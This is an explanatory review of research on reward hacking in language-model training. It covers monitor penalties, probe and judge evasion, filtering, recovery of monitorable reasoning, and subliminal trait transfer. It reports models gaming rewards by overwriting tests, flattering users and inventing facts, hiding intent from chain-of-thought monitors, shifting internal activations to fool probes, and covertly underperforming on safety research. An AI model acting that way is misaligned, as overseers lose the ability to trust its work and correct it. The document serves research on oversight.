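### Penalising what a monitor flags

A developer who tries to prevent this by lowering the reward whenever a monitor detects a hack during reinforcement learning may teach the model to hide its hacking. The best-known example is OpenAI's experiment with penalising "bad thoughts", by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025). According to Khalifa and colleagues' summary, the model first learned obvious hacks, such as rewriting the scripts that graded it. Under more pressure, it stopped revealing its intentions in its chain of thought but kept hacking at a high rate.

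Two later studies extended this result. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) studied how penalties on a model's answers also change its reasoning. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models against probes in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, with results that ranged from honesty to concealment.

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) reports that the outcome in that study depended on the quality of the probe, the size of the penalty and how strongly training restricted the model from moving away from its original distribution. Hacking and evasion were common when the restriction was weak. Models became honest when both the restriction and the penalty were strong enough.

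Penalties therefore don't always produce concealment, and a developer needs to know what determines whether they do. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small openly released model, on three tasks that each had a flaw in the reward.

| Task | What the reward is meant to encourage | The flaw |
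|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | Code that passes the tests | The model's code can replace the tests |
| Medical questions | Agreement with a doctor's answer | Half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess |
| Short biographies | Detail, accuracy and good writing | Detail counts double |

No prompt or earlier training encouraged the model to exploit these flaws, and honest work received at least as much reward. In the medical task, for example, a correct answer received twice the reward of a flattering one. The model still learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses, to fill biographies with invented facts, and to replace the tests in all ten unmonitored programming runs.

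The team ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds, which change the order of the training data and other chance elements. It counted a programming run as hacked if hacks eventually outnumbered correct answers or if the answers broke down into useless text. The model ran without a chain of thought, so the monitors could check only its answers and internal activity.

The experiment used two realistic monitors. One was a probe trained on examples of deception from other settings, and the other was a judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model given a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the specific flaw. On a set of programming answers with known labels, the judge classified 86% correctly and caught 67% of the hacks, while the probe classified 76% correctly and caught 51%.

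In the simplest design, the penalty for a flagged answer equaled the reward for a correct solution. The model still hacked in most programming runs. Models trained against the judge solved only slightly more problems than before training, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did far worse than a model trained on the same problems without the flaw.

### Two ways around a probe

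To see how the model got past the probe, the team gave the same answers to the trained model and the original model, ran the probe on each model's internal activity, and compared the scores. If an answer scores low with both models, the probe already missed that kind of answer before training. If it scores low only with the trained model, training has changed how the model represents the answer internally.

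The model always settled first on hacks in the probe's existing blind spots, much as the selection arithmetic predicts. Once hacking was common, the model's internal activity also shifted so that the probe scored the same text lower. The reward alone was enough to cause this shift, even though training had no direct access to the probe's workings.

The shift is the more worrying of the two because it could also cause errors in other tools that read a model's internal activity, and it would not be visible in the answers. In these experiments it was fairly local, since probes at the monitored layer and one nearby layer gave lower scores but probes further away did not.

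The judge was somewhat worse at recognising hacks that came with a reassuring explanation, and these explanations became more common during training. One type appeared in 5% of hacks when the model was trained without a monitor and 29% when it was trained with the judge. Each such feature correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single one explains its failure.

Judges that played no part in training had many of the same weaknesses as the judge that did. In three of the runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges from other companies fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. Keeping a monitor out of training is therefore not enough to make it a good independent check. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better instructions might have reduced the loss of accuracy.

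### Why random mistakes do less harm

The team also built artificial monitors by randomly reversing some of the true labels. These monitors were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time, but their mistakes followed no pattern that a model could learn. The 70% and 90% monitors prevented hacking at least as well as the probe and the judge, and left the models at least as good at programming. The 70% monitor did this even though it was less accurate than either the probe or the judge had been before training.

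The rewards help explain why. A correct solution earned 3 points, and code that ran earned another half point. A successful hack therefore earned 3.5 points before any penalty. A monitor that was right 90% of the time took away 3 points in nine cases out of ten, so a hack was worth on average

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

When hacking began to spread, the model was solving about 35% of problems. Allowing for false alarms on one answer in ten, an honest attempt was worth

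0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honesty brought more reward than hacking. By the same calculation, hacking brings more once the monitor's accuracy falls below about 82%. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it favours hacking by 1.4 to 0.65 at 70% accuracy, yet the monitor with that accuracy did no worse than the realistic ones.

When the monitor's mistakes are systematic, its average accuracy matters much less. A type of hack that the monitor always misses earns the full 3.5 points, even if the monitor catches every other type. Reinforcement learning tends to find that type because it earns the highest reward.

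Tests on a fixed set of answers can't show how well a monitor will work once a model is trained against it. Four judges had similar accuracy before training, but models trained against the strongest, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against the Qwen judge. Letting a judge reason before its verdict made the Qwen judge more accurate by the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate.

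A probe trained on real hacks from the same task did much better than one trained on deception elsewhere. The team trained the new probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty. None of the repeated runs produced hacks, and the model's internal activity didn't shift. The probe also suppressed hacking in runs with seven new seeds, but there the activity shifted about as much as it had with the original probe. Few developers could afford to complete a large training run to build a monitor and then repeat the run with it.

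### How strong the penalty should be

A monitor has to affect the reward enough to deter hacking. Wong and colleagues measured this effect by dividing the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 training steps, before hacking began. They varied the size of the penalty, how readily the monitor flagged an answer, and whether the penalty was fixed or rose with the monitor's score.

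Stronger signals correlated with less hacking (−0.65). When penalties were small or rare, the model hacked despite them and didn't need to evade the monitor. For probes, stronger signals also correlated with a larger shift in internal activity. That correlation was weaker, with a magnitude of 0.24, but it points to a trade-off. Once the monitor accounts for most of the reward, the model mainly learns to lower the monitor's score.

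In the most extreme design, the penalty rose with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution. Four in ten of these runs broke down. The model gave answers that made no attempt at the problem, because these avoided the penalty that honest but unsuccessful attempts often received. Across the whole study, this happened in only 12 of 670 training runs.

Training can weaken a probe even when the model never hacks. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the probe flagged about 60% of the model's answers at the start, although none were hacks. By the end it flagged almost nothing, and the model had still never hacked, so anyone who looked only at the answers would have called the run a success. But when the team tested the probe on a collection of known hacks, it caught 48% of them, down from 89% before training, which made it much less useful as a warning.

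Zhou and Tao found a related problem with monitors that estimate how early in its reasoning a model settles on its final answer. Settling early can be a sign of cheating, because a shortcut is available before the model has done any reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems with one visible test and some hidden ones, with three runs for each of two versions of the monitor.

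All six runs ended with a median score of zero, the best possible. In three of them, 9% to 16% of answers passed the visible test but failed a hidden one, compared with 88% to 94% in the other three. With one version of the monitor, the run with the lowest average score hacked most. The hacking models had learned to write general planning text first, which delayed the shortcut past the point where the monitor checked.

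Six runs are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, but the same reassuring score accompanied both outcomes, and only the hidden tests distinguished the runs. Zhou and Tao also trained against a probe that had passed an earlier accuracy test but read the wrong part of the text during training. Its score was close to zero from the first step, yet at least 95% of the final answers in every run were hacks.

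### Dropping flagged answers or penalising them

A developer can drop a flagged answer from training instead of penalising it. The model is then neither rewarded nor punished for a hack that the monitor catches. In reinforcement learning, this is the closest equivalent to filtering a dataset.

With probes, dropping flagged answers prevented the entire shift in internal activity that penalties had caused. It didn't stop hacking, because the model could still use hacks the probe had missed from the start. With judges, dropping flagged answers had no advantage over penalising them.

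One monitor used the true labels to remove every answer that met the researchers' definition of a hack, so no hack could earn a reward. Surprisingly, hacking still emerged in four of ten runs.

This happened because an answer counted as a hack only if it replaced the tests without also solving the problem. The monitor therefore kept correct answers that replaced the tests, as well as failed attempts to cheat. The correct answers earned a full reward, so training made replacing the tests more common. When the model did the same on problems it couldn't solve, the result was a hack. The monitor removed those hacks from training, but nothing discouraged the model from producing them.

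The filter applied its standard without error, but the standard covered only part of the behaviour the researchers wanted to prevent. Like other cases in which models learned to hack from perfectly labelled data, this shows that accurate labels aren't enough if the approved answers contain early forms of the unwanted behaviour. A developer could have caught the problem here by labelling every attempt to replace the tests, whether or not the solution was correct.

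An earlier comparison, *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), had made dropping flagged answers look safer. Its models hacked 79% of the time when trained without a monitor. With true labels, penalising flagged answers reduced this to about zero, and dropping them reduced it to 0.9%. The study used three seeds per method and half as many training steps. Even so, it reported that attempts to cheat were slowly increasing when hacks were dropped, but not when they were penalised.

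The earlier study also found that when the monitor made random mistakes, penalties prevented more hacking than dropping flagged answers did, but they did more damage to the model's programming ability. The reward applied to a whole answer, so a false alarm penalized every line of good code in it. Dropping the same answer lost a useful example but didn't teach the model to avoid similar ones.

Training a probe on a task's own hacks can evidently make up for lower accuracy. In a 2025 result, a probe trained on hacks from the same programming task eliminated hacking when used as a penalty, though it was right only 80% of the time during training. With a monitor that was 90% accurate and made random mistakes, one run in three hacked. The 2025 result seems to contradict the later work, but the later study also found such task-trained probes effective.

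### Designs that worked better

Easier training problems can reduce hacking even without a monitor, because a model that often succeeds honestly has less to gain from cheating. At the start of training, the model solved about 20% of the standard programming problems. When the team replaced some of them with easier ones, raising the initial success rate to 49%, only six in ten unmonitored runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training made no real difference, so the easier problems had prevented some hacking and not just delayed it.

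Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the medical and biography tasks. They made the monitors flag answers more readily, used easier problems, replaced the Qwen judge with a stronger one, and discarded answers that the probes flagged instead of penalising them.

In the medical task, the original probe hadn't reduced hacking. The new design cut the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the flaw, but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The improved judge cut hacking by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy.

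The biography task was harder for probes. The improved judge cut hacking by 86.2 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. That probe caught 68% of invented facts in its development data but only about 30% of the hacks that appeared in training. Using easier biographies and dropping flagged answers made this probe slightly less effective, so the recommendations don't suit every case.

An overall score alone would have hidden how poorly supported the unmonitored model's biographies were. That model scored 1.46 on the study's combined measure of detail, accuracy and writing, higher than the 1.25 for the model trained with the improved judge. But the reference text supported only 11% of the factual claims in the unmonitored model's biographies, compared with 23% before training and 32% with the improved judge.

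These results come from one small model, on tasks where the researchers knew the flaw and could label every hack. The researchers recommend fixing the task itself where possible and do not consider a better monitor a substitute.

### When filtering and penalties work

In the number puzzle experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the problem by using the program that checked the arithmetic to remove every hack from o4-mini's solutions before fine-tuning. They then repeated the reinforcement learning, with the loophole still open and no monitor. The Qwen model that had cheated in 96% of its answers now hardly cheated, and it solved about 78% of puzzles, the best result of any method they tried.

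Cleaning the data works best if the bad behaviour comes from the data, which explains why this result looks like the opposite of the one in which dropping every true hack failed. The Qwen model in the puzzle experiment had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, so removing the examples removed the source of the problem. Qwen3-4B, however, discovered without any examples how to replace the programming tests, and it kept earning rewards for doing so.

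Penalties also limited cheating on the puzzle. The team fine-tuned the model on the contaminated data and then reduced the reward for each hack by 25%, 50% or 75%. All three penalties kept cheating below 20%, larger penalties worked better, and the model kept improving at the puzzle. The largest benefits carried over to ordinary programming problems. On one benchmark, hacks fell from 38% to 15% of the answers that passed the visible tests.

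The detector explains much of this success. Cheating in this task always meant changing a file, which a program could spot by comparing the files before and after, so the model had no blind spot to exploit. Most of the behaviour that developers want to correct, such as flattery or subtle dishonesty, leaves no such clear trace.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering with a less exact detector. In one task, each mathematics problem came with its correct answer disguised as an ID number. A model could copy the number and write plausible reasoning around it, so a judge that read the reasoning would often miss the copying.

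The GRIFT method examines how the model would have to change to make a piece of reasoning more probable. Training already computes this as a gradient, a long list of small adjustments to the weights. GRIFT calculates the gradient for a few layers of the model, compresses it, and sorts the results into two groups by similarity. Someone then inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which group contains the hacks. In the experiments, a strong language model did this.

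To use GRIFT in training, the team stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over. The partly trained model wrote new solutions, and the team kept those with correct final answers, filtered out suspected hacks, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. For comparison, they chose solutions either at random or with TRACE, an existing detector that checks how early in its reasoning a model could give a rewarded answer. To measure real ability, they replaced the hidden answer with a wrong one and counted only solutions that stayed correct.

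| Model | Mathematics solved | Programming solved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Trained with the loophole, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Partly trained, before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuned on random correct solutions | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuned on solutions filtered by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuned on solutions filtered by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |

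GRIFT did best in both subjects, but it closed only about a third of the gap in mathematics, and about a fifth in programming, between the partly trained model and the one trained without the loophole. The filtered data weren't clean either. Of the mathematics solutions GRIFT selected, 88% passed the test with a wrong hidden answer, compared with 71% of those TRACE selected.

In programming, two of the filtered or randomly chosen datasets left the model worse than before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on weakly filtered data can be worse than not fine-tuning at all. GRIFT's task was also easier than the monitors' task in the reinforcement learning experiments, because GRIFT selected data once and the model could not adapt to it. Wang and colleagues did not test whether GRIFT would remain accurate if its scores were part of the reward.

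### Undoing concealment after training

Some of the same difficulties arise in monitoring much larger models. OpenAI says that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors when testers instructed them to, though it found Astra less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The company's monitors mostly missed this, and OpenAI could not find the exact cause.

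If a model has already learned to conceal its reasoning, more penalties from the same monitor could make the problem worse. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried a reward that uses no monitor and encourages the model to write reasoning that reveals what its answer will be.

For a question *x*, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, each followed by an answer. The method then calculates how probable each answer would have been after each piece of reasoning. The reward for reasoning *z*ᵢ with answer *o*ᵢ is

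*r*ᵢ = (1/|*o*ᵢ|) [ log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log( (1/*n*) Σₖ *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ) ) ],

where |*o*ᵢ| is the length of the answer. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but averages 0.2 over the whole group, the part in square brackets is log 4, or about 1.4. If the reasoning is so vague that any other piece would have predicted the answer equally well, the reward is zero. Training concentrates on the least informative reasoning.

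A model could increase this reward by inventing a private code, in which harmless phrases signal particular answers. To discourage that, a constraint limits how far training can change the answers that follow a given piece of reasoning. The model can still easily change the reasoning itself.

The team tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained to pass visible programming tests while evading a chain-of-thought monitor. As a control, they rewarded another copy just for writing longer reasoning.

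| Model | Answers that hack | Problems solved | Hacks the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recovery | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for length | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Reward for informative reasoning, no constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| The same reward with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the constraint, the model solved more than four times as many problems as before. The monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks, but undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%. Without the constraint, the model hacked even less, but it solved fewer problems and the monitor wrongly flagged a fifth of honest answers.

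Most of the improvement came from the model changing its behaviour rather than admitting to its hacks. When the researchers gave the original model reasoning written by the retrained one, it wrote correct code about as often as the retrained model did. The original model could already turn sound reasoning into a correct program, but its earlier training had made such reasoning rare.

The method also helped when training had not involved a monitor. The team fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B, an openly released OpenAI model, on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers and described a monitor that would be watching its reasoning. The model then denied defects in 55.6% of conversations about faulty products, and a monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After the recovery training, the model denied defects in 24.5% of such conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of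 the denials.

The reward doesn't include a monitor's verdict, so it doesn't give the model a specific monitor to evade. Anwar and colleagues have not yet established whether the improvement would last through further training or hold against a model actively trying to hide its reasoning.

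## Can clean outputs pass on unwanted traits?

In most of the failures described so far, a filter missed some bad answers or, as in Wong and colleagues' perfectly labelled programming runs, defined "bad" too narrowly. Even if a developer solves both problems and trains only on good answers, the training can still make a model behave worse. The reasoning behind a correct answer may lean towards misbehaviour, and a model that learns to copy that reasoning may pick up the same tendency. An answer can also carry statistical traces of the model that wrote it, which no reader would notice.

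### Honest answers, suspicious reasoning

In the forum post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple programming problems together with tests for its code. One test in each problem was wrong. For a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, a test might list 20 as the correct output for 10, 20 and 0. Correct code returns 0, so it fails that test. To pass, the model has to special-case its code by making it check for that test's input and return the wrong output.

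A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and the model special-cased in 28% of its answers. The researchers drew ten answers to each problem to find honest ones, used a judge model to remove the remaining hacks, then read many of the rest and found two or three hacks the judge had missed. The final dataset had only 146 examples. Mislabelled answers probably don't explain what followed, because the team had already seen the same effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, which didn't need a judge.

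The team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these honest answers twice, once with the instruction to special-case kept in the prompt and once with it removed. The second version is an example of recontextualization, training on an output under a different prompt from the one that produced it. On new problems of the same kind, the model trained with the instruction hacked less than before fine-tuning, while the model trained without it hacked more, even though both learned from the same answers.

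The filter had checked the code but not the chains of thought. Half of these mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified the wrong test. In one, the model noticed the error and remarked that it "could build a simple conditional structure" to get around it if required, then wrote correct code. Such remarks respond to the user's request when the instruction is in the prompt, but training on them without it teaches the model to raise the idea by itself. Most of the reasoning looked harmless, though. One of the researchers picked ten examples at random and judged two suspicious and one borderline.

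This training changes both how often a model considers special-casing and how often it then does it, so the overall rate of special-casing can rise or fall depending on where the model starts. Suppose that after training, a model considers special-casing in 32% of its answers and does it in 25% of those, which is 8% of all answers. If it previously considered special-casing in 10% of answers and did it in half of those, the overall rate rose from 5% to 8%. If it previously considered it in 90% of answers and did it in two thirds of those, the rate fell from 60% to 8%.

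Results from other models fit this pattern. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers without the instruction increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. Every model hacked more after this training than after training with the instruction. Hidden statistical traces rarely pass between different models, so the visible reasoning probably explains much of the effect. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, where hidden traces may have added to it.

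Some readers of the post didn't find the result surprising. One pointed out that the method is a form of context distillation, in which an instruction influences everything a model writes, not only the outcome a filter checks. The reader recommended treating all data written under a bad prompt as contaminated. The researchers agreed that one would expect a milder training prompt to promote hacking, but they were surprised that this outweighed the effect of final answers that were honest every time.

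Another reader suspected that the filter might have removed the problems where hacking comes easily and kept those where a model talks about hacking without doing it. Drawing ten answers to each problem makes this less likely, since a problem that often produces hacks will usually produce an honest answer too. The post also reported that recontextualized training on honest answers led to nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. A further objection was that the ordinary training had kept the instruction in the prompt, so it partly taught the model to hack when told to.

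A further test is to train on the code alone. Two readers predicted that this would mostly remove the effect. If so, a developer could avoid the problem by leaving the reasoning out of the data. One of the researchers expected that choosing examples whose reasoning ignored the tests would partly fix the problem. The researcher predicted that if this halved the mentions of tests, the effect would shrink by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.

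*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* covers one kind of programming task and says this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. But the mechanism does apply to correction loops that keep a model's reasoning. Suppose a guardrail blocks an answer and the software asks for another. The model reasons that it should choose words the filter will accept, then writes a good answer. If the developer trains on that example without the record of the blocked attempt, the model may learn to think about filters when nobody has mentioned one. A second judge could remove such reasoning, but the developer would then be selecting chains of thought by how they look, which people who rely on them as evidence want to avoid.

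### Preferences hidden in numbers

Outputs can carry traces of a trait that people can't see, and removing suspicious reasoning doesn't remove them. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this problem in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. Other students picked up traits from code and from chains of thought, and some of those traits were harmful.

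*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with several animals. For example, the researchers told a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that it loved wolves, then asked it to continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550". They discarded every reply that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and fine-tuned another copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. This student never saw the instruction about wolves. When they asked about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, up to 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% before training.

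A filter that allows only digits is about as strict as a content filter can be, but few developers train chatbots on lists of numbers. An experiment with ordinary prose is closer to what a guardrail does when it rewrites an answer. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase text without changing the meaning. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. A rewritten answer can therefore have exactly the content the developer wants while its wording passes on a trait of the model that rewrote it.

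The strength of the effect varies widely. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in eight new kinds of training task. When the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student almost 100% of the time, but a preference for giraffes didn't pass at all. In *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, seven of eight models picked up a habit of choosing a particular letter in multiple-choice questions, but the shifts ranged from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. The forum post *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* calls the effect "very brittle", because changing any one of many details can remove it.

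### Why the starting weights matter

Subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and student start from the same weights. A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. Let its output in a number task be *a* + *b*, and let its preference for owls be *b*. A teacher acquires a trait that raises *b* by 0.2, so its number output also rises by 0.2. A student with the same starting weights is trained to copy that output. Training splits the change equally between the two weights, so *b* rises by 0.1 and the student's preference for owls increases, although its training data had nothing to do with owls.

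Suppose another student's number output is also *a* + *b*, but its liking for owls is *a* − *b*. The same training raises both weights by 0.1, so this student learns the numbers equally well, but its liking for owls doesn't change because the two increases cancel.

The argument extends to models with any number of weights. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ, and let *J* be a table of how much each output in the training task changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. One small step of training that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

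δ = η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ,

where η is the size of the step and *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying this by the teacher's change measures how far the two point in the same direction:

δ · Δ = η ‖*J*Δ‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's weights, and it moves towards them whenever the two models' training outputs differ. If the student has a different starting point, the teacher's Δ has no particular meaning for it, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

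Each output that the student copies adds one row to *J*, and so one more direction in which its weights can change. *zroe1's Shortform* reports this effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. When a student copied only the extra outputs, its weights changed in about as many directions as there were extra outputs.

The calculation leaves out two features of the experiments with language models. It assumes that the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, but in most experiments the student trains only on the tokens the teacher generated. Also, a teacher that gets its trait only from an instruction in its prompt has the same weights as the student, so Δ is zero. Researchers therefore needed another explanation of how the student's weights come to reflect the teacher's prompt.

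### The dispute over the mechanism

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that a prompt such as "You love cats" has much the same effect as a steering vector. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text, to push its behaviour in one direction. Training then builds a similar vector into the student's weights.

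To find the teacher's vector, they measured how much the prompt shifted the model's activations on average:

*v*_teacher = average over *x* of [ *h*(trait prompt, *x*) − *h*(neutral prompt, *x*) ].

Here *x* is a request for numbers and *h* is the model's activations after reading it. The student's vector is the average change in *h* that fine-tuning caused, measured with the neutral prompt given to both the original model and the student. The two vectors became steadily more similar during training. The vector of a student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers showed almost no such similarity.

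The researchers then tested whether the vectors caused the effect. The student picked up almost none of the trait when they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, but did acquire the trait when they replaced the prompt with the vector. Undoing the student's shift along its vector removed more than half of the trait's effect on its behaviour, so the vector seems to account for most of the transfer, but perhaps not all.

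This account also helps predict which traits will pass on. Across 16 animals, the team found a correlation of 0.75 between how strongly the steering vector changed the original model's preferences and how strongly the student picked up the preference. For four animals, including giraffes, the vector had no effect and the students did not pick up the preference. The account also suggests why hidden traits rarely pass between different models. A steering vector usually helped a model predict number sequences written by a teacher of the same kind, but steering an OLMo model this way made it worse at predicting sequences from Qwen.

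Nief and colleagues consider the effect much more fragile. They trace it to LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights *W*₀ alone and adds a small correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) *BA*.

Training adjusts the matrices *B* and *A*, while α sets the size of the correction and the rank *r* limits how complex it can be. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights instead. With the Qwen model's usual system prompt, the share of answers mentioning wolves was 1.0% at rank 2, peaked at 50.4% at rank 32 and fell to 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

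The system prompt also mattered. The usual prompt tells the model that it is Qwen. The researchers also trained and tested with other prompts, including one that tells the model that it is ChatGPT. These are the results at rank 32.

| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| Qwen | None | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 95.7% |
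| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.7% |

The student's new preference apparently depended on words that appeared in every training example. When the researchers switched off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect disappeared. This dependence gives developers little protection, because a chatbot normally runs with the same template, and often the same system prompt, that it was trained with.

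A forum post from July 2026, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, disputes the claim about LoRA. Earlier studies had used one learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, for every rank, but low ranks need a higher rate. With the rate tuned for each rank, the trait came through at low ranks after only 10,000 examples, while high ranks and full fine-tuning needed more data. With 250,000 examples it came through at every rank, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the data grew to a million examples.

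The variety of the data mattered more than the amount of training. Repeating the same 10,000 examples up to 40 times passed on the trait less effectively than training twice on 25,800 different ones. A possible reason is that only new sequences add more of the rare points where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to these points in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*.

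The reply suggests that "artefact" is too strong a word, but full fine-tuning still required far more data than the original demonstrations used. Some correction loops produce that much. For example, the four rounds of revision in Constitutional AI would give more than 730,000 revised answers. But an ordinary model has much weaker quirks than a teacher model told to love wolves, so the amount of data doesn't by itself show that the model would pass on a noticeable trait.

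If clean outputs do pass on an unwanted trait, a developer might not recognise it. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teacher models preferences for particular colours, cities and animals, then measured how much training increased the student model's probability of giving each answer in the same category. A teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 comparisons, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one. That answer was often closely related to the teacher's preference, such as a similar colour.

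Checking a student only for its teacher's known quirks could therefore miss a change, and so could checking too early. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* describes a run in which the student almost never named cats as its favourite animal during the first thousand training steps, even though the probability it gave to "cat" was rising throughout. The rise didn't show in its answers because the method of choosing words excluded unlikely ones.

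### What a correction loop can pass on

Corrected outputs usually come from the model being trained or from a close relative with the same starting weights, and hidden traits pass most easily between such models. But the model being trained can acquire a new trait only if the model that wrote the data differs from it in some way. If a model resamples its own answer under its ordinary prompt, the wording reflects only habits the model already has.

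A hidden prompt makes the model that writes the training outputs behave differently from the student, and developers usually want the student to pick up that difference. Context distillation depends on this. The student can also pick up unintended side effects, which a content filter may miss. For instance, a safety instruction might make a model a little colder or more suspicious of users without making any single answer cold enough to reject. When a second model writes the corrections, the student could pick up any trait that differs between them. The risk of hidden transfer is greatest if both models come from the same base model, which is the result of the first and longest stage of training.

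Choosing examples can pass on a trait as well, even if no model with that trait wrote anything. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* demonstrates this with ordinary preference data. For each request *p*, the researchers calculated how much an instruction *s* to love owls would strengthen a model's preference for the chosen answer *r*⁺ over the rejected one *r*⁻:

score = [ log P(*r*⁺ | *s*, *p*) − log P(*r*⁻ | *s*, *p*) ] − [ log P(*r*⁺ | *p*) − log P(*r*⁻ | *p*) ].

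They kept the highest-scoring 5% of examples and used them for preference training. The student never saw the instruction, but after training it mentioned owls more often when asked for a short story.

A guardrail that filters data also chooses which examples the model trains on. A judge model may slightly favour a certain tone or political outlook, even if nobody designed it to, and its choices across thousands of acceptable answers would reflect that preference. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the concern to rewards, where a judge's scores pass on hidden traits. The owl experiment was an extreme case because it selected directly for the trait and discarded 95% of the data. A guardrail that accepts nine answers in ten has much less room to pass on a preference.

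### Training a different model

If hidden traits depend on shared starting weights, a developer could avoid many of them by training a different base model on the corrected outputs. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers a related plan for a powerful model that its developer suspects is seriously misaligned. The developer has that model perform many tasks, removes any examples of bad behaviour, and trains a weaker, more trustworthy model on the rest, aiming to recover the powerful model's abilities without any misalignment.

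Training a second model on filtered outputs could work better than cleaning up the original training. To make the first model capable, the developer may have had to train it on tasks on which it often cheated. Once the model is capable, the developer can collect examples only from tasks on which it behaves well. Filtering is also easier than in reinforcement learning, because the filter makes one pass over a finished set of examples. However, a first model that is already scheming could still plant subtle flaws in the examples.

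Redwood Research's main suggestion is to use the original base model as the student. Copying the results of reinforcement learning back into that model takes far less compute than the reinforcement learning itself, and the base model is less likely to have coherent aims of its own. Going back to it also avoids bad habits that the student would otherwise start with, and lets the developer choose better examples. But the teacher was trained from the same base model, so the two still share the starting weights that subliminal learning depends on.

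Redwood Research lists a similar danger among the ways its plan could fail. Even harmless examples contain a lot of information about the model that produced them, so training on them might recreate that model's internal structure in the student, including its faults. Redwood finds this plausible, but hopes the student might imitate many possible agents instead of becoming one consistent schemer, which would make its failures more varied and easier to catch.

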